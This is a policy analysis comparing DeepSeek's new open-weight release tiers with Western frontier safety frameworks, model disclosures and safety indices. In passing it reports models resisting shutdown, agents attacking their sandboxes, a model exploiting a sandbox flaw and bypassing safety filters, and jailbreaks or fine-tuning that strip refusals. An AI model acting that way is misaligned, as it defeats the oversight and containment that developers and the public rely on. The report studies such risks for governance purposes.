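On 3 December 2026, eight days after Concordia AI published its assessment, DeepSeek posted the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on its website. DeepSeek still intends to release weights, but the conditions now depend on how each new model compares with those already available. If a model is weaker than the best downloadable one, DeepSeek can release it after routine checks. If it matches the best closed models, DeepSeek must keep the weights private unless it has documented a safety margin. DeepSeek is not known to have published any earlier rule that could stop it from releasing weights.

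The document was gone from DeepSeek's website by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The Chinese news site published screenshots of the page from both days and relied on copies that social media users had saved. DeepSeek is not known to have explained the removal or withdrawn the policy. It may only be correcting the text, but for now its commitment is weaker than it looked on 3 December.

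### How DeepSeek decides on a release

DeepSeek assesses each model in four risk areas. It considers whether a model could mount large-scale cyberattacks, and whether it makes chemical or biological weapons easier to design, develop, obtain, release, spread or use. The other two areas are harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large populations, or swaying people who make very important decisions. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) explains that loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. Loss of control includes self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

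In each area, DeepSeek assesses what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Whether the safeguards are enough depends on how people get the model. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek therefore approves hosted services and open weights separately, so a model that passes for one may fail for the other.

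DeepSeek tests every open-weight candidate without guardrails, because people who download the weights don't get the filters on its servers. R1's jailbreak results showed how much safer a model can look when tested with the filter on. But the model keeps its refusal training when the filter is off, and press accounts of the policy do not mention testing a version retrained for harm. Without such a test, DeepSeek would measure only the risk of the model as downloaded, not the risk after a determined attacker retrains it.

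DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models, which people can use only through an app or API. It makes these comparisons separately for each risk area and ignores overall rankings, since a model with mediocre average scores could still be the best at hacking. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the three tiers.

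| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse red lines, apply mitigations, test without guardrails, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
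| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show through red-line analysis that a documented safety margin remains, and get the committee's approval |

In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek assesses how close the model comes to any of five red lines from the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For each possible harm, DeepSeek records the severity, the likelihood, and the uncertainty and its sources. It also records the model's marginal contribution, which is what this release adds to the existing risk, and its cumulative contribution, presumably the risk that builds up over many releases.

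At L2, DeepSeek prefers mitigations that still work after release. An example would be removing dangerous material from the training data rather than relying on a filter on its own servers. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. It can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to the news site 凤凰网科技.

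The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also keeps the teams that evaluate models independent of those that manage releases. That should make it harder for a product manager to pressure a tester, but staff with an interest in a launch may still sit on the committee that approves it. Press accounts don't include the members' names or how they vote.

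DeepSeek will evaluate models during training, at deployment and at major version updates. It might not evaluate an update it considers minor, even though such an update could move a model up a tier. The October update to V4.1-Flash was supposedly minor, but it made the model much better at command-line tasks.

### Two worked examples

Concordia AI found V4-Pro-0813 weaker than the best open-weight models in every area it tested, which would place the model in L1 in each of those areas. DeepSeek would have to complete its standard evaluation, including the tests without guardrails, before releasing the weights, but it would not need a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

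That outcome is less obvious for loss of control, because the unguarded model often interfered with its own shutdown. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the tiers in terms of capability. If so, the shutdown result would not affect the tier, since V4-Pro-0813 had little ability to copy itself or to act covertly for long. 程 describes L1 in terms of risk, in which case a model with modest abilities and a strong tendency to resist shutdown might belong in a higher tier. DeepSeek could still stop an L1 release if it judged the remaining risk unacceptable, but it has set no threshold for shutdown resistance.

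Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that is unremarkable in biology but very good at hacking. It finds 40% of the errors planted in a set of laboratory procedures, while the best downloadable model finds 50%, so DeepSeek's model is L1 in biology. It solves 25% of ExploitGym tasks, which makes it L2 in hacking if the reference models are V4.1-Flash, at 15.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, at 33.7%.

The model's knowledge of biology and its hacking skills are in the same weights, so DeepSeek can't publish one without the other. The hacking result therefore determines the conditions for release. For the red-line analysis, DeepSeek considers a criminal gang that downloads the model and uses it to write exploits. It concludes that the gang could attack small companies much faster than before but could not cause a national emergency. DeepSeek then retrains the model without the security data, as Moonshot did, and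 tests it again without guardrails. It might also give security companies early access, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. If the committee approves, DeepSeek publishes the weights. If not, it can still offer the model as a hosted service if the service passes a separate review.

The model's biological abilities would never get a red-line analysis. If the best downloadable model could already help a novice make a weapon, this one might too, but DeepSeek would still place it in L1.

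Real scores can also be harder to classify than these. On CyberGym, V4.1-Flash scored 88.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.5%. If GPT-5.6 Sol were the frontier reference, that result would put V4.1-Flash at L3 in hacking. But on ExploitGym, V4.1-Flash scored less than half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, which would put it at L2 at most. Its lead over GLM-5.3 on ExploitGym was only about three tasks out of 869, too small to show which model is better.

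ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. Some judgement is unavoidable when tests disagree, but staff who want to release a model could choose the test that puts it in a lower tier. DeepSeek should therefore name its tests and reference models before it sees the scores.

### How the limit moves

DeepSeek's tiers are relative thresholds, because they depend on what other models can do. A model's tier can therefore change when other developers release new models, even if the model itself stays the same. An absolute threshold is a fixed level of ability or harm, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and other developers' releases don't affect whether a model meets it.

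Hacking scores from mid-2026 show how quickly this can happen. In Zhipu's longer ExploitGym runs, GLM-5.2, released in June, solved 4.5% of the tasks, and GLM-5.3, whose weights came out about ten weeks later, solved 15.0%. If each was the strongest open-weight model on that test at the time, a model that solved 10% would have been classed as L2 in July and L1 in September, even though it would have been equally useful to an attacker in both months.

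V4-Pro-0813 may have changed tier in the same way. When DeepSeek released it on 13 August, its CyberGym score of 83.3% was higher than those of GLM-5.2 (77.2%), Qwen3.8-Max (78.5%) and Kimi K3 (80.0%). Judged on this test alone, it would probably have been L2 in hacking and needed the committee's approval. About two weeks later, Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5%, and V4-Pro-0813 would have dropped to L1.

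The case for a relative threshold rests on marginal risk. If attackers can already download a model that solves 15% of exploit tasks, one that solves 12% gives them little new. Withholding it would protect almost nobody and deprive other people of its benefits. DeepSeek lists several benefits, including faster research, outside scrutiny of how models behave, and keeping data on one's own machines. Open models also help defenders, as Hugging Face's investigation with GLM-5.2 showed, because defenders can run them locally and build security tools with them.

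A relative threshold is also easier to apply, because DeepSeek can run the same test on two models in a few days. Working out whether a model would really help someone make a weapon takes detailed study of attackers, materials and laboratory skills, and the answer may still be unclear, as it was for most of the models the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested in 2025.

The marginal risk argument is weaker when a new model is cheaper or easier to use than the stronger model it is compared with. A small model that runs on a laptop could give hacking skills to people who can't afford the hardware for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its scores could place it in L1 even if it increased the number of capable attackers. DeepSeek's record of marginal contribution should include this wider access, but the tiers, as reported, do not.

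The more serious problem is that small increases add up. Suppose the best open-weight model solves 15% of exploit tasks, and several developers then take turns releasing models that each solve three percentage points more than the last. After five releases, the best open-weight model solves 30%. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal contribution, although together they have doubled the success rate of the best model attackers can download. DeepSeek could even raise its own limit, because an L2 model it releases may become the one its successor has to stay below. Tse and colleagues warned about this kind of accumulation in their open-weight framework, and Moonshot's aim of staying behind the "absolute frontier" has the same weakness.

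The L3 boundary also rises whenever a company releases a stronger closed model. If a DeepSeek model falls just below the new boundary, DeepSeek could publish its weights under the L2 conditions, without the controls that the other company keeps over its hosted model.

DeepSeek has some protection against helping open models cross the red lines in small steps, because it must analyse the red lines for any model at L2 or L3. If it applies them strictly, it can't release an L2 or L3 model that crosses them, however small the step. But L1 models require no red-line analysis. If another developer released weights that crossed a red line, DeepSeek's next model could be nearly as dangerous and still be L1.

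Some of the damage would already have been done, as a defender of the policy could argue, but additional dangerous models would give attackers lower prices, better support and more versions to choose from. The record of cumulative contribution could help, but DeepSeek is not known to have set a threshold at which it would block a release. A better rule would be to periodically run a red-line analysis on the strongest open-weight model and stop treating L1 as routine once that model gets too close to a red line. DeepSeek would need only one analysis for each risk area rather than one for every release.

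### What DeepSeek must publish

DeepSeek will publish a model card with every general-purpose model, and a technical report where it considers one appropriate. According to 程, these documents must cover at least:

- the model's name, version, release date and provider
- its architecture, size, context length and the types of input and output it handles
- how DeepSeek distributes it and under what licence
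- its intended uses and known limits
- its training data, and how DeepSeek handled personal information in that data
- a statement that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, with the risk areas covered, a summary of the results, the main conclusions and the reasons for release

DeepSeek's V4 model card already covers much of this, but none of the last item. The summary of results must also include any outside evaluations, although DeepSeek has not promised to commission one for each model. If DeepSeek follows the rule, it will have to publish results in biology and chemistry and its reasons for releasing the weights, neither of which appeared in any of its earlier reports.

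A summary could still omit the model's tier, the reference models and the scores on individual tests, since the reported list doesn't require DeepSeek to give them. DeepSeek might satisfy much of the list by stating that it evaluated the model in four risk areas and found the risk acceptable.

DeepSeek has also not committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins. This matters because the margin is the whole basis for releasing an L3 model's weights. DeepSeek could call the margin sufficient whether a model fails every important step of making a weapon or only the last one, and readers could not check which was the case.

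Keeping some of the analysis private is reasonable, because a detailed account of where a model falls short could show attackers what they still need to learn. DeepSeek could show the full analysis to an outside assessor and publish the assessor's conclusion. It could also publish the tier, the reference models and the scores, which would reveal little of use to attackers.

The licence is another weak point. 程 reports that the licence and acceptable-use terms are meant to cover all the harms in the policy. But DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which has no rules against harmful use, and ChinaTechNews expects DeepSeek to keep doing so. To ban cyberattacks, DeepSeek would have to change the licence or attach separate terms. A ban would give honest companies clearer rules but do little to stop criminals.

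After a release, DeepSeek will watch for public reports of problems and take feedback from users, which it can use in its next model.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds mainly by what a model could help someone do, rather than how it compares with its rivals. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats a model as "High" risk in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a High model stays High after competitors release better ones. Under DeepSeek's policy, the same model could move from L3 to L1 within a year or two.

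Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets critical capability levels, each tied to a way a model could cause severe harm. It also sets earlier alert thresholds to give the company time to respond before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind must make a written case that its safeguards are good enough before releasing the model.

Anthropic has moved further from automatic rules. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, from February 2026, relies more on regular reports about the overall risk from Anthropic's models. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

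| | Thresholds | When the developer holds back | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, December 2026 | Comparison with other models, then red lines at L2 and L3 | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable; no L3 weights without a documented margin | Model card with a summary of results and reasons for release |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Fixed High and Critical levels | No release at High without sufficient safeguards; no further development at Critical until safeguards meet the required standard | Summary of test results and safeguards with major releases |
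| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical capability levels, with earlier alerts | No release at a critical level until the company accepts the safety case | Test results with major models; aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Capability thresholds and an overall judgement of risk | Delay if it leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is significant | Risk reports every three to six months |

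Some of the American policies also take competitors' behaviour into account. If another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can relax its own requirements. It must first confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the change to its requirements and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Any delay by Anthropic depends partly on whether it is ahead of its rivals. DeepSeek normally starts by comparing itself with competitors, while OpenAI treats such a comparison as an exception that it has to justify.

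OpenAI combined both approaches when it released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger model for harmful biology and hacking tasks and found that the fine-tuned model did not reach its High threshold. It then concluded that releasing the weights would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. DeepSeek could do the same by running a red-line analysis on every open-weight candidate, including those in L1, and using the tiers only to decide how much extra scrutiny a model needs.

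DeepSeek's policy has some of the same gaps that the Future of Life Institute found in the American frameworks, such as a lack of numerical thresholds. But it gives more attention to open weights, which the American frameworks mostly treat as one form of release among others.

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further than DeepSeek in slowing development before a model is ready for release. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to allow more time for safety work, according to Yicai. DeepSeek plans to test models during training and adjust the data or methods if the results are worse than expected, but press accounts of its policy mention no condition for stopping a training run. Waiting until release to make a decision could be too late to prevent loss of control,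 since V4.1-Flash's agents were already attacking their sandboxes during training.

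## Chinese model reports and Western system cards compared item by item

Anthropic and OpenAI cover all eight parts of a dangerous capability disclosure for their newest models. Moonshot and Zhipu cover six each, DeepSeek covers four and Alibaba two. But some American companies have also disclosed little. In 2025, Meta published less about its model's hacking ability than Zhipu and DeepSeek did a year later.

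### The eight parts side by side

In the table below, "Numbers" means the developer or an outside tester it worked with gave figures. "Stated" means a description in words, which is all some items need. "Absent" means nothing is known to have been published.

| Part | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | Zhipu GLM-5.3 | Alibaba Qwen4-Max | Anthropic Fable and Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI gpt-oss |
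|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Tests | Numbers | Numbers | Numbers | Absent | Numbers | Numbers | Numbers | Numbers |
| Baselines | Numbers | Numbers | Numbers | Absent | Numbers | Numbers | Numbers | Numbers |
| Elicitation | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Thresholds | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
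| Safeguards | Absent | Numbers | Stated | Stated | Numbers | Numbers | – | Numbers |
| Outside testers | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Numbers | Numbers | – | Stated |
| Release decision | Absent | Stated | Stated | Absent | Stated | Stated | – | Stated |

Google's column comes from the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 table and describes an older model than Gemini 4. Its dashes mark parts that table doesn't cover. Zhipu's column is for GLM-5.3 because the company is not known to have published results from its safety evaluation of GLM-5.4. The gaps in Alibaba's column are the least certain because they are based on press accounts of the launch.

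The table makes the Chinese developers' test reporting look broader than it is. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu get the same mark for tests as OpenAI, but the three Chinese developers report figures only for hacking. Moonshot's figures come from a single test with about 21 problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate chapters on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to improve AI systems in its table of contents.

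The comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek because it leaves out the assessment of V4-Pro-0813 that the company commissioned. Including that assessment would fill in the entries for safeguards and outside testers and extend the risk areas to biology and chemistry. DeepSeek would still have no threshold and no stated reason for releasing the weights, though its December policy promises reasons for future models.

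Another gap is in testing how models tend to behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. It also reports a test of whether the model avoids a honeypot (bait that looks like an easy way to cheat) while working on difficult ExploitGym problems. DeepSeek and Zhipu also used ExploitGym, but only to measure how well their models could hack.

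### Biology in two American disclosures

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model "High" for biology and chemistry. The model's system card has one group of biology tests for the High level, another for the Critical level above it, and others that are only for information.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights three exploratory tests. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and estimates how likely the experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. In EUREKA-Bench, the model must devise a new method for a task in computational biology, such as predicting how stable a protein is, and OpenAI scores accuracy and novelty separately. In the third test,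 Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone, with harmless organisms standing in for dangerous ones.

These tests are about doing new research, which matters most for weapons that don't exist yet. They are also small. Bio-Probe has about as many experiments as Moonshot's hacking test appears to have problems, so its scores must be similarly imprecise.

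SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the clearest human baselines. One of its tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, consists of difficult questions drawn from research and laboratory work. GPT-6.2 Astra answered about 61% correctly, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The score excludes questions the model refused, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than how much of that knowledge an ordinary user could get.

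To bring out that knowledge, SecureBio tested several versions of the model. One had the same safeguards as the public product. Another had OpenAI's biology guardrails switched off but could still refuse requests on its own. A third, called "railfree", had neither protection. OpenAI suggested ways to elicit the model's full capabilities, while SecureBio kept control of the methods.

Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism, and one test measures whether an AI agent can evade those checks. The railfree version scored 69.8%, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8%. The version with only the guardrails off should have refused to try, as earlier models had, but it refused just 2.1% of requests. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping, but a user could have applied the same advice to the original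 sequence.

SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test, and launched the model on 17 November. Chinese disclosures lack this kind of evidence, in which an outside tester finds a specific fault and the developer fixes it before release. The guardrails blocked all of these requests throughout, so the public was never directly exposed to the fault, but a jailbreak that got past the guardrails would have met almost no resistance.

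Anthropic gave more weight to a trial in which people had 16 hours to complete a demanding task with Mythos, one of two forms of its newest model. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare earths, a group of metals. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains how the two forms differ. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions, which approved organisations can apply for.

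Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

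A trial like this is more relevant than a quiz because it measures what people produce with the model's help. However, the time savings are estimates. Comparing the participants' work with that of a similar group who had the same 16 hours but no model would give a firmer result.

Anthropic compares such evidence with two thresholds defined in its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

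The results affect what customers can do. When a safeguard flags a biology question, most Claude applications pass it to the older Opus 5 model, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Researchers can apply for fuller access.

### The nearest Chinese equivalent

No Chinese developer is known to have published its own biology scores for a current model. Tencent came closest by presenting a conclusion about Hy4 at a launch, but reports of the launch included no scores. The biology chapter in Concordia AI's assessment of V4-Pro-0813 is the closest equivalent to one in a Western system card.

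It covers some of the same steps, including comparisons with human baselines and runs with and without guardrails. But DeepSeek had set no threshold for the results, which came too late to change the model people had already downloaded.

The version tested matters even more than the timing. SecureBio's published biology test used a railfree (unrestricted) version of GPT-6.2 Astra that never left OpenAI's control, so the public can't use it. Anyone with the right hardware could make an unrestricted version of the Chinese model V4-Pro-0813 by fine-tuning away its refusals, but no published biology test of such a version is known. Concordia AI tested the model through an API and did not retrain it.

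### An American open-weight release

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are hosted models, and publishing a model's weights raises different questions. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are a fairer comparison with the Chinese releases. OpenAI released them in August 2025, more than a year before the Chinese documents in the table, yet its disclosure covers all eight parts.

OpenAI's most important step was to fine-tune the larger model for malicious use. It gave the model a web browser for the biology tasks and trained its hacking skills on capture-the-flag challenges. Even after this training, the model stayed below OpenAI's High threshold and did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. Outside experts reviewed the method. None of the four Chinese developers is known to have published a test of this kind, although they release the weights of most of their models, which makes such a test necessary.

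gpt-oss is an imperfect example to copy for two reasons. It was less capable than OpenAI's best closed models, so with a bad result the company would have lost only a secondary product, whereas DeepSeek and Zhipu release their flagships. OpenAI also justified the release partly by comparing gpt-oss with existing open models, including Chinese ones that had come out without biology tests. Small increases in risk could still add up if releases are judged this way.

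Meta's disclosures about Llama 4 compare less favorably with the Chinese reports. Meta released the model's weights in 2025 and said it had tested whether the model could automate cyberattacks and find and exploit security flaws. The Future of Life Institute's table lists threat modelling and purpose-built challenges for Llama 4 but no named benchmarks or scores, and the institute found nothing on autonomous AI research or scheming (a model secretly pursuing goals of its own). A company choosing between open models could learn more about hacking ability from Zhipu's card for GLM-5.3.

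xAI was more forthcoming about Grok 4. It named its biology, chemistry and cyber benchmarks, gave scores, and tested the model for deception and persuasiveness. But its entry lists no human baselines or framework classification. Grok 4's disclosure therefore resembled what DeepSeek and Zhipu later published on hacking, over more risk areas.

The institute's table is blank for the three Chinese companies on AI research and scheming, as well as on weapons and hacking. The one addition was that Zhipu had run its final safety evaluations on the same version of GLM-4.6 that it released. The table doesn't show what those 2025 evaluations tested.

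### Weaknesses of the Western cards

The most serious weakness is that developers make the final judgement themselves, often without a clear rule. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but wanted to know what result would have counted as reaching it. He described Anthropic's approach as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". The published results don't show whether Anthropic would have decided differently if the feasibility score had been 5 out of 10 instead of 3. This is a milder form of the problem with DeepSeek's undefined safety margins.

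Mowshowitz disagreed with another of Anthropic's decisions, that the model had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI research inside Anthropic had sped up by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as three. Informed readers can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, which is an argument for publishing it and for not trusting the developer's summary.

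METR's October 2026 review, a more detailed challenge, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models carried a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

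Ordinary readers could not have discovered that. A long report can omit the most important evidence, and its length may make readers less likely to suspect the omission. Still, METR could make this criticism only because Anthropic had written a detailed argument and shown an outsider some of the evidence behind it. DeepSeek has published no such argument.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and had become too easy to distinguish between strong models. That may well be correct, but it means a developer can discount a test after its model reaches a warning level. Developers could avoid suspicion by replacing outdated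 tests before evaluating their next model.

The same card discloses some unflattering behavior. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files elsewhere, which Anthropic rated as low severity. In internal use, the model got around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. DeepSeek's account of agents attacking their sandboxes gave no such rate.

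Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the card, so outside testing is a supplement even in the fullest Western disclosures. Some Western scores are also hard to compare. On a hacking test called CyScenarioBench, Anthropic lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but notes in a footnote that the two laboratories' scores come from different tasks. DeepSeek and Zhipu based their hacking scores on public benchmarks, which other groups can run.

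EconoTimes reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, and the company still released it. The framework allows this if the safeguards are good enough, so the release depended on OpenAI's own judgment of its safeguards, not on the published threshold alone.

### How two outside indices score the developers

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on how they manage risk. For the 2025 editions, the institute collected public documents and survey answers on more than 30 indicators. A panel of independent experts then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 narrower questions about what they disclose, with one point or none for each.

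| Developer | Safety Index, July 2025 | Safety Index, December 2025 | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | 46 |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | 35 |
| Google | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | 41 |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | 14 |
| Zhipu | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | – |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | 31 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | 32 |
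| Alibaba | – | D- (0.98) | 26 |

The figures in brackets are grade-point averages. In the December 2025 Safety Index, the three leading American companies were well ahead, and the other five developers were within 0.2 points of one another, with Zhipu slightly above Meta. On the transparency index, DeepSeek was almost level with OpenAI and scored more than twice as high as xAI. Neither index included Moonshot in 2025. The July 2026 edition of the Safety Index credited only American companies with fuller safety frameworks.

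DeepSeek does better on the Transparency Index partly because most of the index's questions have little to do with dangerous capabilities. The first 15 in the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* are about training data, and a company could earn all 15 points without testing whether its model can write an exploit. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek four of these points, two for explaining where R1's synthetic training data came from and what it was for, and two for describing how the company cleans its data.

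The scoring is strict in some places and generous in others. DeepSeek mentioned web pages, e-books and licensed material but got no point for explaining how it acquires data, because it didn't make clear whether it had crawled the web itself or used existing collections. Yet a company can earn a point for disclosing what its data labelers are paid by saying that it doesn't know. This makes sense for an index that measures openness, but it means a high score is not a sign of good practice.

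Timing may be the largest source of error in the grades for Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute assessed DeepSeek in November 2025 on R1, which was then ten months old. Both 2025 indices came out before Zhipu and DeepSeek published hacking scores, Moonshot tested its data removal, or DeepSeek wrote its release policy. As of December 2026, those grades predate most of the disclosures in the table above.

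Assessors who rely on English sources could also miss Chinese documents, such as the summaries of safety practices that CAICT published on its website in July 2025. The pages that Stanford CRFM cites for DeepSeek's 15 data questions are all in English, including the English version of the company's disclosure page. The CAICT summaries were probably too general to have raised anyone's grade by much, but assessors could miss a fuller Chinese document in the same way. Such errors can also raise a company's grade, as may have happened with Zhipu's disputed safety framework.

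The July 2025 Safety Index qualified its own standards by noting that self-regulation and voluntary disclosure are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies have less need to set their own rules because China already regulates advanced AI. An index based on published policies will therefore tend to favour American companies, even if a Chinese competitor manages the same risk equally well in private.

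Neither index can include what companies tell the government confidentially. Chinese developers have to submit safety assessments to regulators before offering a chatbot to the public, and the authorities don't publish them. The official criteria are mostly about content safety, so the filings may contain little about hacking or biological weapons.

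## Why Chinese developers have published little, and what might change it

No Chinese developer appears to have explained publicly why it reports so little about dangerous capabilities, so any account of motive is partly a guess. There is reasonable evidence for two causes. Chinese rules make developers test mainly for unlawful or offensive content, and some developers run other safety tests without publishing the results. Chinese models are no longer too weak to have anything worth reporting, as an older explanation held. Any explanation must also account for why Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot published hacking scores for their models in 2026 but no biology scores of their own.

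### What Chinese law makes developers test

The main legal duty comes from rules on generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued in 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register it and pass a security assessment before launch. The company must show, among other things, that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects individuals' rights.

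*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a recommended national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation, sets out how to test for this. It took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks, covering content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Developers sample their model's answers, and at least 90% must be free of all 31 risks. They must also drop any training data source with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content. The test bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website.

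The standard grew out of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a February 2024 document from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Some of the risks in the document, such as bias, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, would be familiar anywhere. Others, including how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history, are specific to Chinese censorship, according to an introduction to the English translation.

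None of this measures whether a model can hack. The standard also requires models to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, and to answer all others. If a request for an exploit reads like ordinary security work, the model could easily be required to answer it.

Companies that file must submit their assessment report to the regulator, but the public sees only a list of names and filing numbers. The list had reached 796 services by 28 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported that DeepSeek was already on it a year earlier. A customer can therefore confirm that DeepSeek has filed, but can't see how its model scored.

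The duty also applies to services. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service to the public through a chat window, an API or something similar, and model weights on a download site don't fit that definition well. Releasing weights may therefore get less scrutiny than launching a chatbot, even though only the chatbot can be withdrawn.

The rules explain fairly well why Chinese developers put so much work into content safety. They explain less well why developers are silent about everything else, since a company can test and publish more than the law requires. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, more than two years before California's law requiring such frameworks took effect. Zhipu also published its hacking scores in August 2026 without any change in the Chinese standard.

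Chinese companies also helped write the 2025 standard, whose 41 drafting organisations include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax. In a February 2024 text, TC260 had told developers to pay close attention to long-term risks, and had mentioned self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. None of the categories Zhang and colleagues list for the standard covers these abilities. It isn't clear who wanted to leave them out of the required tests, or why.

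### Whether the models were too weak to matter

In 2025, a Chinese developer could reasonably have thought that its models were too far behind to be dangerous at hacking. The Shanghai AI Laboratory put every model it tested that July, Chinese and Western, in the green zone for hacking.

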